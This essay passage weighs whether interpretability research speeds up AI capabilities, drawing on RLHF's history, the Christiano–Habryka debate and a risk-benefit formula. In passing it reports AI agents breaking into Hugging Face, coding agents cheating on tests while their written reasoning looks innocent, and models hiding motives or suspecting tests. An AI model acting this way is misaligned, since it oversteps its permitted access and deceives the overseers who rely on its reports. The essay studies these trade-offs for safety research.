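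An interpretability scan can stop a release only if the company acts on bad results. OpenAI now has an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, and an interpretability test would need a similar rule. Otherwise managers could cite reassuring scans to justify a release but explain away worrying ones. In 2025 Amodei thought it was too early for governments to mandate these scans, since nobody knew what such a law should require, but he wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability before release. Disclosure would at least let outsiders see when a company had ignored a bad result.

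Barez and colleagues argue that requiring a full explanation before release would delay useful products and reduce the feedback from real use that helps safety researchers. They would generally let developers deploy AI once it meets practical, carefully defined thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses.

### How developers respond to safety gains

Safety research can also lead developers to take more risk. Economists have studied a similar effect in drivers since 1975, when Sam Peltzman argued that people in safer cars drive more dangerously and cancel out the benefit. Later research mostly found a smaller effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for instance, found that greater seat belt use reduced deaths, with no significant sign of riskier driving.

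For AI, let *x* be how fast a developer builds and deploys stronger models, and let *q* be the danger that comes with each unit of speed. Total risk is then

*R* = *q* × *x*

If interpretability lowers *q* by 20%, total risk rises only if the developer speeds up by more than 25%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

Whether it speeds up that much depends on what more speed is worth. Suppose each extra unit of speed brings the developer a benefit proportional to *x*⁻ᵏ, where a larger *k* means that the benefit of going faster runs out sooner. The developer speeds up until the next unit's benefit only just covers its own expected loss from the added danger, which is proportional to *q*. Solving for *x* and multiplying by *q* shows that total risk is proportional to

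*q*^(1 − 1/*k*)

If *k* is 1, the developer's response exactly cancels the safety gain. If *k* is 2, halving the danger lowers total risk by about 29%. If *k* is 0.5, halving the danger leads the developer to go four times as fast, and total risk doubles. In this model, safety research therefore increases total risk when *k* is below 1, which means the value of going faster declines slowly. This could happen in a race where the winner takes most of the market, because a company keeps benefiting from more speed until it is ahead.

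The model assumes that safety concerns limit how fast a developer moves. If a chip shortage is the limit instead, a safer method cannot speed the company up, and the full safety gain remains. Safety does sometimes seem to be the limit. In 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Better safeguards would have let it restart sooner, but the requirements OpenAI mentions concern isolation, monitoring and alignment training, not explanations of how a model works.

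False assurance makes the response much more dangerous, because the developer reacts to the danger it perceives. When *k* is 1, an accurate tool would leave total risk unchanged. But suppose an interpretability result leads the developer to believe the danger has halved, so it doubles its speed. If the real danger has fallen by only 10%, total risk rises by 80% (0.9 × 2 = 1.8). An exaggerated safety result can therefore be worse than no result, which is the strongest argument for the kind of checks that Méloux and colleagues propose.

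Even with accurate tools, a developer can take too much risk if it ignores the harm to everyone else. A company that would suffer all the harm from a catastrophe would accept a higher total risk only for a larger benefit. A real company would suffer a small part of that harm, so some of the extra risk would fall on people who gain little in return.

### From revenue to stronger models

Deployment speeds up capabilities only if the money it brings in pays for more research or computing power. Suppose explanations raised a company's revenue by 5% and let it buy 5% more computing power. If its computing power was already growing fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has grown, the company would reach any given level of computing power about 13 days sooner. The effect would be smaller if investors would have supplied the money anyway or if there were no more chips to buy.

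Wider deployment can also help competitors, who can use a released model to build their own. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a classifier that blocks work such as designing AI chips and building systems for training frontier models, because it worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. The company said it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

Commercial demand for explanations could also give developers a reason to keep models' reasoning readable. Companies may be able to make models slightly more capable by letting them reason in internal activity instead of readable text, but they might give up that gain if customers pay more for a model that people can inspect. This benefit depends on customers being able to tell an accurate explanation from one that only sounds plausible, which people struggled to do in most of the experiments on reliance.

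Nobody seems to have measured how much revenue interpretability brings in. Most AI products sell without it, so it probably adds little compared with the investment that followed ChatGPT, which also grew out of safety research.

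## What RLHF's commercial success shows about dual-use safety research

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers had developed to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. The method turned out to be dual-use, meaning that it served both safety and capabilities, so it is the obvious precedent for the worry that interpretability will do the same. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and Oliver Habryka, the critic of Goodfire's plan, have argued in detail about how much RLHF sped up AI.

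### Why safety researchers built it

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that it isn't clear how to write a reward for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A simple reward that only approximates the goal often produces a system that scores well without doing what people wanted, which is one reason to fear that powerful AI will pursue the wrong objectives. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the system's behavior and asked which was better. A separate network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions became the reward.

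OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgements, which took a person less than an hour. When the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand, the resulting backflip was clumsier. The method could also reward behaviour that only looked right, a weakness that still worries safety researchers. One robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the object.

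Christiano never expected RLHF to be enough. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that he wanted to move on to harder problems, such as training AI when people can't easily judge what it has done. The methods he had in mind all learn from expensive human judgements, and he meant RLHF to convince machine-learning researchers that this was practical, because most of those he spoke to before 2017 thought it wasn't.

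### The three steps

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them through supervised training, without a reward.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to score the answers they preferred more highly. If answers *A* and *B* have scores *r_A* and *r_B*, the predicted chance that a person prefers *A* is

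1 / (1 + exp(*r_B* − *r_A*))

An answer that scores one point more than another should therefore win about 73% of the time.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is

*r* − *β* log(*p* / *p*₀)

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives the answer, *p*₀ is the probability before this step began, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for changing. If *β* is 0.1 and an answer has become 100 times as likely, the penalty is about 0.46 points. Without a penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to fool the reward model, much as the robot fooled the camera.

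### InstructGPT and its commercial value

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, gave an example of the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might offer to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on a web page. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

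The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

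The safety results were more mixed. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic. It was no less biased than GPT-3.

The researchers also feared that companies would not adopt a safety method that made models worse. RLHF at first lowered scores on several standard benchmarks, a drop they called an "alignment tax", so they mixed in some of GPT-3's original training data, which recovered most of the loss. Some spillover into capabilities is hard to avoid, because the safety methods that companies adopt willingly are often ones that improve the product.

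In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default language models for its paying developers. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) called this the first time the company had used its alignment research in a product. OpenAI suggested that RLHF mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users struggled to bring out with prompts.

### What is left of RLHF in 2026

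RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides post-training into supervised training, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The last has grown fastest. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) dates its rise to DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Several developers now also train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then train one general model to match the relevant specialist on each task.

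Developers still use human preferences to train models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions crowd workers who help improve its models by choosing between answers. Lambert writes that many papers after ChatGPT offered supervised training as a cheap approximation to RLHF, but that developers seeking the best performance have repeatedly found they cannot easily do without preference training. The reinforcement learning itself may be easier to replace. For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta used a reward model only to pick out good answers, then trained the model on preferences with a simpler method.

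### Christiano against Habryka

Christiano published his defence of RLHF in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF had not yet had much effect on AI companies' income, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it by the time it did matter. He also doubted that avoiding RLHF would delay AI for long. He expected people to underestimate what models could do, then make up most of the delay by investing more suddenly once they noticed.

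Habryka replied that he was very confused by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He believed that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that it had the same effect as about $10 billion of additional investment in capabilities. He credited at least half of that to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. OpenAI had released GPT-3 two and a half years earlier, and in that time the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up RLHF was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees.

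Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free, convenient assistant that anyone could talk to, released when few people realised how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. He also expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without Christiano. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing a commercial bottleneck.

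Christiano thought a stronger objection to safety researchers' work at OpenAI was that they had helped to train language models at all. He also conceded that much of the research RLHF was supposed to make possible had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size. Methods based on debate between AIs needed models roughly 100 times larger than he had expected before they started giving interesting results. Safety researchers could therefore perhaps have waited for someone else to build RLHF and lost little.

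### The comparison of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

Two OpenAI models from 2022 provide the best available test of Christiano's claim about supervised training. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written answers and model answers that people had rated 7 out of 7, the top rating. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better.

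Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* found that text-davinci-003's advantage over the older model depended on the task. Given four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 classified 87.2% of 250 restaurant and business reviews correctly, compared with the older model's 91.6%. Without examples, its accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older model's. It was also much better at writing poems that rhyme, but its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, compared with the older model's 23. Scale had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback, so it had a reason to make the newer model look good.

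Some evidence supports Christiano. A commenter on *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF* recalls that for much of 2022 many people, including some who studied these models, mistakenly assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. If RLHF made an enormous difference, someone would probably have noticed sooner. But the InstructGPT experiments support Habryka, because 73% of the time the contractors preferred the final model to the one trained only to imitate written answers.

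The two results may be compatible, since text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings of the model's own answers. Its training shows what a company could do without reinforcement learning while still using that feedback. OpenAI may also have changed other things in text-davinci-003, including the data.

One participant in the discussion suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones, which would matter a lot to a company worried about its reputation. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became hostile to some users, and Habryka took this as a sign of how a product without RLHF behaves. But he was relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because Sydney often repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not.

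### From $10 billion to weeks

Christiano and Habryka disagreed more about causes than about amounts. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large technology companies spend internally. On that definition, $10 billion is 2 to 5% of the total, which Christiano said he could probably accept. He had thought Habryka was using a much narrower definition.

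Christiano guessed that 2 to 5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. This is reasonable, because if investment doubled every year, a lasting increase of 2% would make it reach any given level about 10 days sooner, and 5% about 26 days sooner. The effect on AGI's arrival should be smaller, since progress also depends on things other than money. Including ChatGPT's other effects, Christiano estimated that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

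Habryka thought the money that ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, which brought his estimate to 8 to 16 weeks. If RLHF was responsible for half of that, its share is four to eight weeks. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, after reports that no consumer product had ever gained users so fast. If that increase applies to the whole 8 to 16 weeks, the estimate would be 12 to 24 weeks.

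Christiano's estimate for his own work is far lower. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his involvement in RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

All of these numbers are guesses, and one commenter thought Habryka's total for AI investment was much too high. If the total was $100 billion, an extra $10 billion would be 10% of it. Even then, a severe critic's estimate implies that ChatGPT, one of the most successful products in history, brought AGI forward by less than six months. Anyone who expects interpretability to have a larger effect has to explain how. It might, for example, help AI systems improve themselves.

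### Which interpretability tools could do the same

RLHF was valuable because GPT-3 had abilities that customers couldn't easily use. An interpretability tool could have a similar effect if it made use of information that a model encodes but that is missing from its answers. Goodfire's probes for hallucinations in Gemma are the closest example. Probes that detect reward hacking could also speed up development, because developers now depend heavily on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and a model that learns to pass those checks without doing the task wastes expensive training and is a worse product. Probes that block dangerous requests could let a company release a model it would otherwise hold back.

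None of these has had an effect close to RLHF's, but RLHF also looked unimportant for years. Christiano helped build a language-model prototype in mid-2017 that didn't seem promising enough to scale up, and OpenAI didn't complete its first RLHF project on language models until 2019. RLHF took almost five years to get from the backflip experiment to OpenAI's default product. Goodfire set out its plan for intentional design only in February 2026, so the lack of a commercial breakthrough is weak evidence about the method's eventual effect. But people remember RLHF because it succeeded. Debate came out of the same safety research and had no comparable effect on products, so RLHF is a poor guide to the effect of a typical safety idea.

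RLHF was also easy for other companies to copy. It needed a few dozen contractors and a little extra computation, and the contractors only had to read what the model wrote. A probe, by contrast, measures the internal activity of one model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each model and find examples to train it on. A large company can afford this. Natural language autoencoders are less likely to make training cheaper because they take so much computation to run.

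Whether substitutes are available probably matters most. A developer that wants its model to make fewer false claims can let it search the web, pay for a stronger model to grade its answers, or collect better data. Christiano saw supervised training as such a substitute for RLHF.

But the history of RLHF is also a reason not to assume that substitutes will appear. Habryka recalled that, before ChatGPT, people told him RLHF couldn't be a commercial bottleneck, because otherwise capabilities researchers would already have been working on it. Some people now expect little spillover from interpretability for a similar reason. If Habryka was right about RLHF, a large, well-funded field can overlook a valuable method for years.

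Interpretability has the fewest substitutes when the information a developer needs exists only inside the model, for instance when a coding agent cheats on a test and its written reasoning looks innocent. A probe that catches the cheating is hard to replace, both as a safety tool and as a way to make the agent more useful to customers.

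## Which kinds of interpretability research carry the most spillover

Interpretability research includes both checking whether one chatbot lies and working out why large networks learn so well. A team trying to build a stronger model would care much more about how networks learn. Projects can be compared by whether their results hold for one model or for all of them, whether they explain values and deception or learning and architecture, and whether a capabilities team could use them without doing more research.

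The finding about induction heads held for transformers in general and explained how they learn from context, though H3's designers still had to invent a new layer to use it. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed how one model behaved when it suspected a test, which doesn't help anyone design another model. Subject matter alone is an unreliable guide to spillover. RLHF began as research into giving AI systems the right goals, but it worked on language models in general and was easy to copy.

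### Alibaba's use of feature dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders produce lists of readable features, called feature dictionaries, and at least one major developer has tried these dictionaries at several stages of its work. In April 2026 Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen-Scope, 14 sets of sparse autoencoders for seven of its Qwen models. The company wrote in the announcement that interpretability can be "one of the core engines driving model evolution".

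Alibaba's researchers used interpretability to write training data. They looked for features that their existing examples rarely or never activated, then generated new examples to fill the gaps. They report that this made the data about 15 times as efficient. They applied the method to toxic text, which is a safety problem, but it would work equally well for gaps in a model's knowledge of chemistry.

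They also dealt with models that repeat themselves endlessly. This happens so rarely that there are seldom any cases to penalise during reinforcement learning. If it occurred in one answer out of 10,000, a batch of 1,000 answers would have only about a 10% chance of including one. The researchers therefore turned up the features associated with repetition so that the model produced more bad answers to learn from. To stop Chinese words appearing in English answers, they penalised the responsible features directly during fine-tuning.

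The announcement does not say whether any released Qwen model depended on these methods. DeepMind's team had found that simpler methods often did as well as sparse autoencoders, so Alibaba might have achieved some of this without them. Still, Alibaba trains its own leading models and thought the tools were worth building.

### Seven kinds of work compared

In the table, "documented" means that someone has used the work to improve or control a model, and "argued" means that the rating is based on reasoning. Nobody has surveyed which of this work companies use, so an "argued" rating isn't evidence that they ignore it.

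| Kind of work | Holds for | Explains | Usable without more research? | Spillover | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and monitors | One model at a time | Whatever the researcher has labelled | Yes | Low for catching deception, higher for grading answers | Documented: Goodfire's cheap training reward |
| Audits of a single model | One model | Mostly values and deception | Only to repair that model | Low | Argued |
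| Steering | One model at a time | Whatever behaviour the researcher picks | Yes | Low to medium | Documented: Alibaba's control of language and style |
| Feature dictionaries | One model at a time | Anything the model represents | Yes, once trained | Medium | Documented: Qwen-Scope |
| Theories of how networks store concepts | All models, if correct | Architecture and learning | Rarely | Low so far, possibly high | Argued |
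| Studies of training dynamics | All models, if they hold at scale | Learning | Rarely | Low so far, possibly high | Argued |
| Tools used inside training | One model, though the method is general | Either | Yes | High | Documented on a small scale: Goodfire and Alibaba |

The size of the effect is debatable in every row, because documented use of a method doesn't show that it brings stronger AI much sooner. Tools used inside training, such as Goodfire's, rate highest because they change the model directly.

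A tool can also be specific to one model while the method for making it is general, as with Goodfire's probes. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), Mckernon and Shovelain, of the research group Convergence Analysis, say they think narrow work is unlikely to spill over. They suggest Nanda's analysis of how a small network does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) as an example. But they add that the techniques researchers develop along the way may have uses nobody foresaw. Their main example of spillover, DeepMind's Chinchilla result, came from comparing hundreds of training runs, so it counts as interpretability only on a very broad definition.

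### Targeted against exploratory research

Garrett Baker, who called interpretability "net-bad" in the discussion of H3, objects mainly to research without a narrow aim. He thinks capabilities are easier to improve than alignment, so most of the easy discoveries will help capabilities, and researchers who explore a network without a specific goal will mostly make those. He expects researchers who study only a model's values to find less, but a larger share of what they find to help alignment. Baker wants projects where "if it ever has any use, that use is going to be for alignment".

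He supports this with two cases. Anthropic set out to understand transformers in general, and others used its findings to design H3 and Hyena. A smaller group, Team Shard, studied how models represent values and came up with activation additions, an early form of steering. Mckernon and Shovelain similarly consider it much safer to study what an AI values than how it plans, because a developer can use knowledge of its planning to make it plan better.

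The pattern rests on only two cases, and others complicate it. A participant in the same discussion mentioned another steering method, an alignment technique that its inventors based partly on exploratory research into a network trained on the board game Othello. Steering also has uses outside alignment. Alibaba offers it as a way to control a model's language and style.

Baker's critics also replied that a targeted project can solve only the problem it targets, while open-ended work may reveal problems that nobody knew to look for. Baker answered that researchers can test for each suspected kind of problem directly and, if they have to explore, can publish only the results that bear on safety. Selective publication might have worked for induction heads, which explained an ability every developer wanted, but it relies on researchers recognising dangerous findings.

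Safety examples support both targeted and exploratory research. The Sonnet 4.5 audit in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* was targeted, because the model had already written that it suspected a test before anyone steered it. Goodfire's analysis of Olmo's training data was more exploratory, and it predicted a change in the model's stories that nobody had thought to test for. The change was silly, but the same method could reveal a dangerous one. Casper, who sees interpretability mainly as a way to find and fix bugs, said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that engineers benefit from exploratory and theoretical work "all the time", even if indirectly. He meant this as a point in favour of such work, but those engineers include people building stronger models.

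### When readable models perform worse

Casper observed that more interpretable models are usually less capable, which suggests that some interpretability research has almost no spillover. His examples included methods that force a network to keep concepts apart, divide it into modules or pass its information through a narrow layer. He thought publishing such work might be especially important, since it does little for anyone who only wants a stronger model. He made exceptions for tools that edit models and for some architectures.

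According to a comment connected with *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, an essay on LessWrong, useful sparsity (keeping most of a network inactive or unconnected so that people can follow the rest) takes 100 to 1,000 times more training compute. If algorithms improve three- to sixfold a year, as published estimates suggest, even a 100-fold increase would set a developer back by between two and a half and just over four years. The extra compute makes these methods safe to publish, but a company in a race would not accept the delay, so they are unlikely to be used.

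The trade-off doesn't apply to most of the work in the table. *How interpretability can be impactful* distinguishes tools that inspect a finished model from training methods and architectures that make a model readable. Only the training methods and architectures can make a model worse, because probes, audits and feature dictionaries don't change it. Inspection can still influence model design, since H3's designers learned from researchers who had only inspected transformers.

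There are also newer counterexamples. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kong and colleagues split each neuron into several sparser ones without increasing the number of connections in use. The neurons responded to fewer unrelated things, and the networks became more accurate on logic problems and image classification. But splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well, so the gain required little knowledge of what they represented. *DUNE* (2026) presents another method for separating mixed neurons without losing predictive performance. If results like these hold for large language models, companies will adopt readable designs willingly, and those designs will no longer be free of spillover.

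### Toy models and interpretability-assisted RLHF

Nanda wrote in 2023 that he would be surprised if his work on grokking, in which networks suddenly learn a general rule, directly helped capabilities. The work concerned very small networks and puzzles far from commercial AI. Hobbhahn could imagine someone using it to understand why networks generalise quickly, then changing training so that they do it sooner, but he thought the research helped alignment more than capabilities.

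Research on small networks can still speed up capabilities. The research behind H3 relied on them too, and it mattered that large models use the same mechanism. A general way of recalling earlier text is more likely to be useful elsewhere than a trick for modular arithmetic.

Nanda expected more spillover from interpretability-assisted RLHF, where developers use a model's internals to improve the feedback it learns from. He thought this could easily boost both capabilities and alignment, and Goodfire's experiment with Gemma has since produced gains in both. Nanda still wanted people to practise it, partly to learn whether it breaks the interpretability tools and makes failures harder to see.

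### A full theory of superposition

Research on superposition, where networks store more concepts than they have neurons, is the hardest to rate. Baker expected a solution to be mostly harmful, while Nanda called superposition one of the biggest open problems in mechanistic interpretability and said work on it was well worth the spillover. They may have had different solutions in mind.

One form of the theory would explain how to read stored concepts back. Suppose a layer stores two rare features in a single number, using positive values for one and negative values for the other. A reader that can only multiply and add will miss at least half the variation in each feature. A reader that can also treat positive and negative values separately will recover both features almost perfectly, as long as the features rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues organise the theory around what each kind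 of reader can recover. In a real model, nobody knows the features beforehand, so researchers still have to find them.

A 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread has a similar aim. It proposes separating a network's "real weights" from "interference weights", which exist only because features share space. Researchers could then usually ignore the interference, though Anthropic was not fully convinced that this is safe for alignment. Results like these would help auditors a great deal, but they give little guidance on how to build a better model. Hobbhahn and Chan thought the risk would be greater if an insight into transformers made features readable everywhere in the network, without researchers having to fit a decomposition.

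A theory of why sharing space makes models better would be more useful to a capabilities team. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, offer one. If a layer has *m* dimensions (independent numbers, also called its width) and has to store *n* features, with *n* larger than *m*, then however cleverly it arranges them, the largest squared overlap between two features is at least

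(*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))

For 50,000 features, this overlap is about 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 at 2,000. When a model of width *m* has far more features than dimensions, the overlap is roughly 1/*m*, and the error it causes should shrink at the same rate. Liu and colleagues fitted four families of open language models and found that the error due to model size fell as 1/*m*^0.91, close to their prediction. Doubling the width of a model in DeepMind's Chinchilla family takes about 5.7 times as many parameters, so they consider widening models an inefficient way to improve them. They suggest encouraging superposition instead, so that smaller models can match larger ones.

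In one toy model, weight decay alone controls superposition, the overlap between features. Weight decay is a standard part of training that shrinks a network's weights. Networks of the same width made fewer errors when they had more superposition, but safety researchers would often prefer less. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small classifier had as many dimensions as classes, so nothing needed to overlap, and none of 1,000 attempts to fool it with slightly altered inputs succeeded. A developer who fully understood superposition could therefore make models either harder to fool or cheaper to train, and only cheaper training brings an immediate commercial reward.

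So far this work has produced little design advice. Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature and examined only the last step of the language models, leaving out the layers where most of the computation happens. The design they gave as an example of encouraging superposition already existed, so the theory explained its success afterwards. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, started from superposition to ask whether a developer should use parameters for more layers or wider ones. They trained 152 model shapes with up to 50 million parameters and found that the best number of layers grew as the 0.46 power of model size, or about 2.9-fold for a model ten times as large. But they found that rule by comparing the trained models' errors. The quantity they derived from the theory can be measured only after training, so developers still need to run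 the experiments.

The most striking number comes from studies of training dynamics. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) treats superposition as affecting how quickly error falls during training. Shi and colleagues report that, in a toy experiment of this kind, the exponent governing that fall was up to ten times as large with superposition. If the exponent rose from 0.1 to 1, halving the error would take twice as much training instead of about 1,000 times as much. Nobody has shown a comparable speed-up in a language model, and the survey found no general result linking superposition to better generalisation or more efficient use of data.

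Baker thought the rating also depends on when AGI arrives. He expected a solution to superposition to bring many alignment benefits in the short term, and to look better the closer AGI is, presumably because capabilities researchers would have less time to exploit it. By that reasoning, someone who expects AGI sooner than they did in 2023 should now worry less about publishing a solution.

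## How the gains and harms can be added up

Baker's conclusion about superposition depends on how much solving it would help alignment, how much it would help capabilities, and how soon AGI arrives. Most disputes about interpretability depend on quantities like these, but people rarely estimate them. Nobody knows the true values, but a simple formula shows how large each would have to be to change the answer.

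### A formula with illustrative numbers

Benefits and harms need a common unit, and the obvious one is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The net effect of a year of interpretability research is then

*N* = *R* − *w* × *h*

*R* is how far safety uses of the research lower that probability, in percentage points. *w* is how many weeks sooner powerful AI arrives because of the research, and *h* is how many percentage points of risk each of those weeks adds. If *N* is positive, the research makes people safer overall.

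It is hard to guess *w* directly, so it helps to break it up:

*w* = 52 × *a* × *b* × *c*

A year of AI progress is 52 weeks. *a* is the share of this progress that comes from better ideas rather than more computing power, *b* is interpretability's share of those ideas, and *c* is the fraction of interpretability's contribution that others would not have made as soon.

Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.02 and *c* is 0.5. These figures are illustrative, though 0.6 is close to published estimates of the role of algorithms. The result is 52 × 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.3 weeks (roughly two days). If each week adds 0.02 percentage points of risk, the harm is about 0.006 percentage points, or about one chance in 16,000. The research breaks even if its safety uses lower the risk by the same amount.

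If interpretability supplies 20% of the ideas instead of 2%, AI arrives about three weeks sooner, and the research has to lower the risk by 0.06 points to break even. Three weeks is still well below the 8 to 16 weeks that Habryka attributed to ChatGPT. The table shows the break-even point for other values of *h*.

| Risk added per week | Break-even if interpretability supplies 2% of ideas | Break-even if it supplies 20% |
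|---|---|---|
| 0.002 points | 0.0006 points | 0.006 points |
| 0.02 points | 0.006 points | 0.06 points |
| 0.2 points | 0.06 points | 0.6 points |

An audit could plausibly meet the lower bar. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a company is about to release a model that would cause a catastrophe. A tool that makes the company 0.6 percentage points more likely to stop the release lowers the total risk by 0.006 points. If interpretability's share is 20%, the tool would have to make the company about six percentage points more likely to stop the release. In Anthropic's hidden-motive test, natural language autoencoders raised the auditor's success rate by about ten percentage points. But a real model may hide its motives better than one trained for a test, and the company would have to act on the finding. The tool also took more than a year of research to develop.

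### Where the numbers could come from

A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%, and that this could change the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. These guesses give a rough basis for *h*. If AGI is ten years away, going 10% faster brings it forward by about 47 weeks, so each week adds 0.002 to 0.02 percentage points to the risk. If AGI is three years away, the same speedup brings it forward by only 14 weeks, so each week adds 0.007 to 0.07 points.

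The value of *b* depends on what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal studies of attention, such as work on attention sinks, and credits them with many fundamental improvements. On that definition, *b* could be far above 2%. But engineers did much of this work to solve their own problems and would have done it without any interest in safety. A funder who wants to know the effect of paying for safety research should exclude that work.

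*c* depends on timing, because most of a head start disappears once another laboratory makes the same finding, except for what people built on it in the meantime. *R* needs a similar discount, because it should include only safety benefits that nobody else would have delivered in time.

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, an essay on LessWrong, offers a shorter test. It argues that most practical alignment techniques both bring powerful AI sooner and make a good outcome more likely, so people should compare the two effects instead of labelling a technique "alignment" or "capabilities". In the formula's terms, research is worth doing if *R*/*w* is larger than *h*. The essay argues that RLHF had too poor a ratio because it helped a lot with the alignment needed to sell a product and much less with the alignment needed to survive superintelligence. It also warns that people who join AI companies to work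 on alignment tend to look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for a project they can just about defend to their acquaintances.

### Christiano's argument from numbers of people

Christiano's defence of RLHF included a general argument that *b* is small. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI, they aren't trying to speed up AI progress, and each additional person adds less when many are already working on the same problems. He therefore expected their accidental contribution to be a small part of total progress.

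The model of research that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic illustrates the last point. In this model, progress grows as the 0.55 power of research labour, so removing 2% of the researchers would slow progress by about 1.1%. This assumes that those researchers work on capabilities full time, so people who work on something else should contribute less.

But averages can mislead in a field where a few people do much of the important work. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* quotes an anonymous expert who says that top researchers and engineers contribute large amounts of total progress "single handedly". Christiano, for example, guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who sped up AI most between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He also accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn his general argument,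 and complained that critics mostly didn't engage with those details.

The answer also depends on what interpretability researchers would otherwise do. An academic who commented on Hobbhahn and Chan's post pointed out that most people who can do this research can also do capabilities research, and will publish something either way. If they would have produced 3% of the year's ideas as capabilities researchers and produce 2% as interpretability researchers, their choice of field slows AI down. In its essay on the trade-off, Convergence Analysis suggests that if safety-minded researchers left interpretability, commercial researchers might do the same work less cautiously. But it suspects that commercial researchers already far outnumber the safety-minded ones, who might therefore change little by leaving and could do a lot of good elsewhere in AI safety. Research that passes the break-even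 test can therefore still be a poor use of someone's time.

### When benefits and harms grow together

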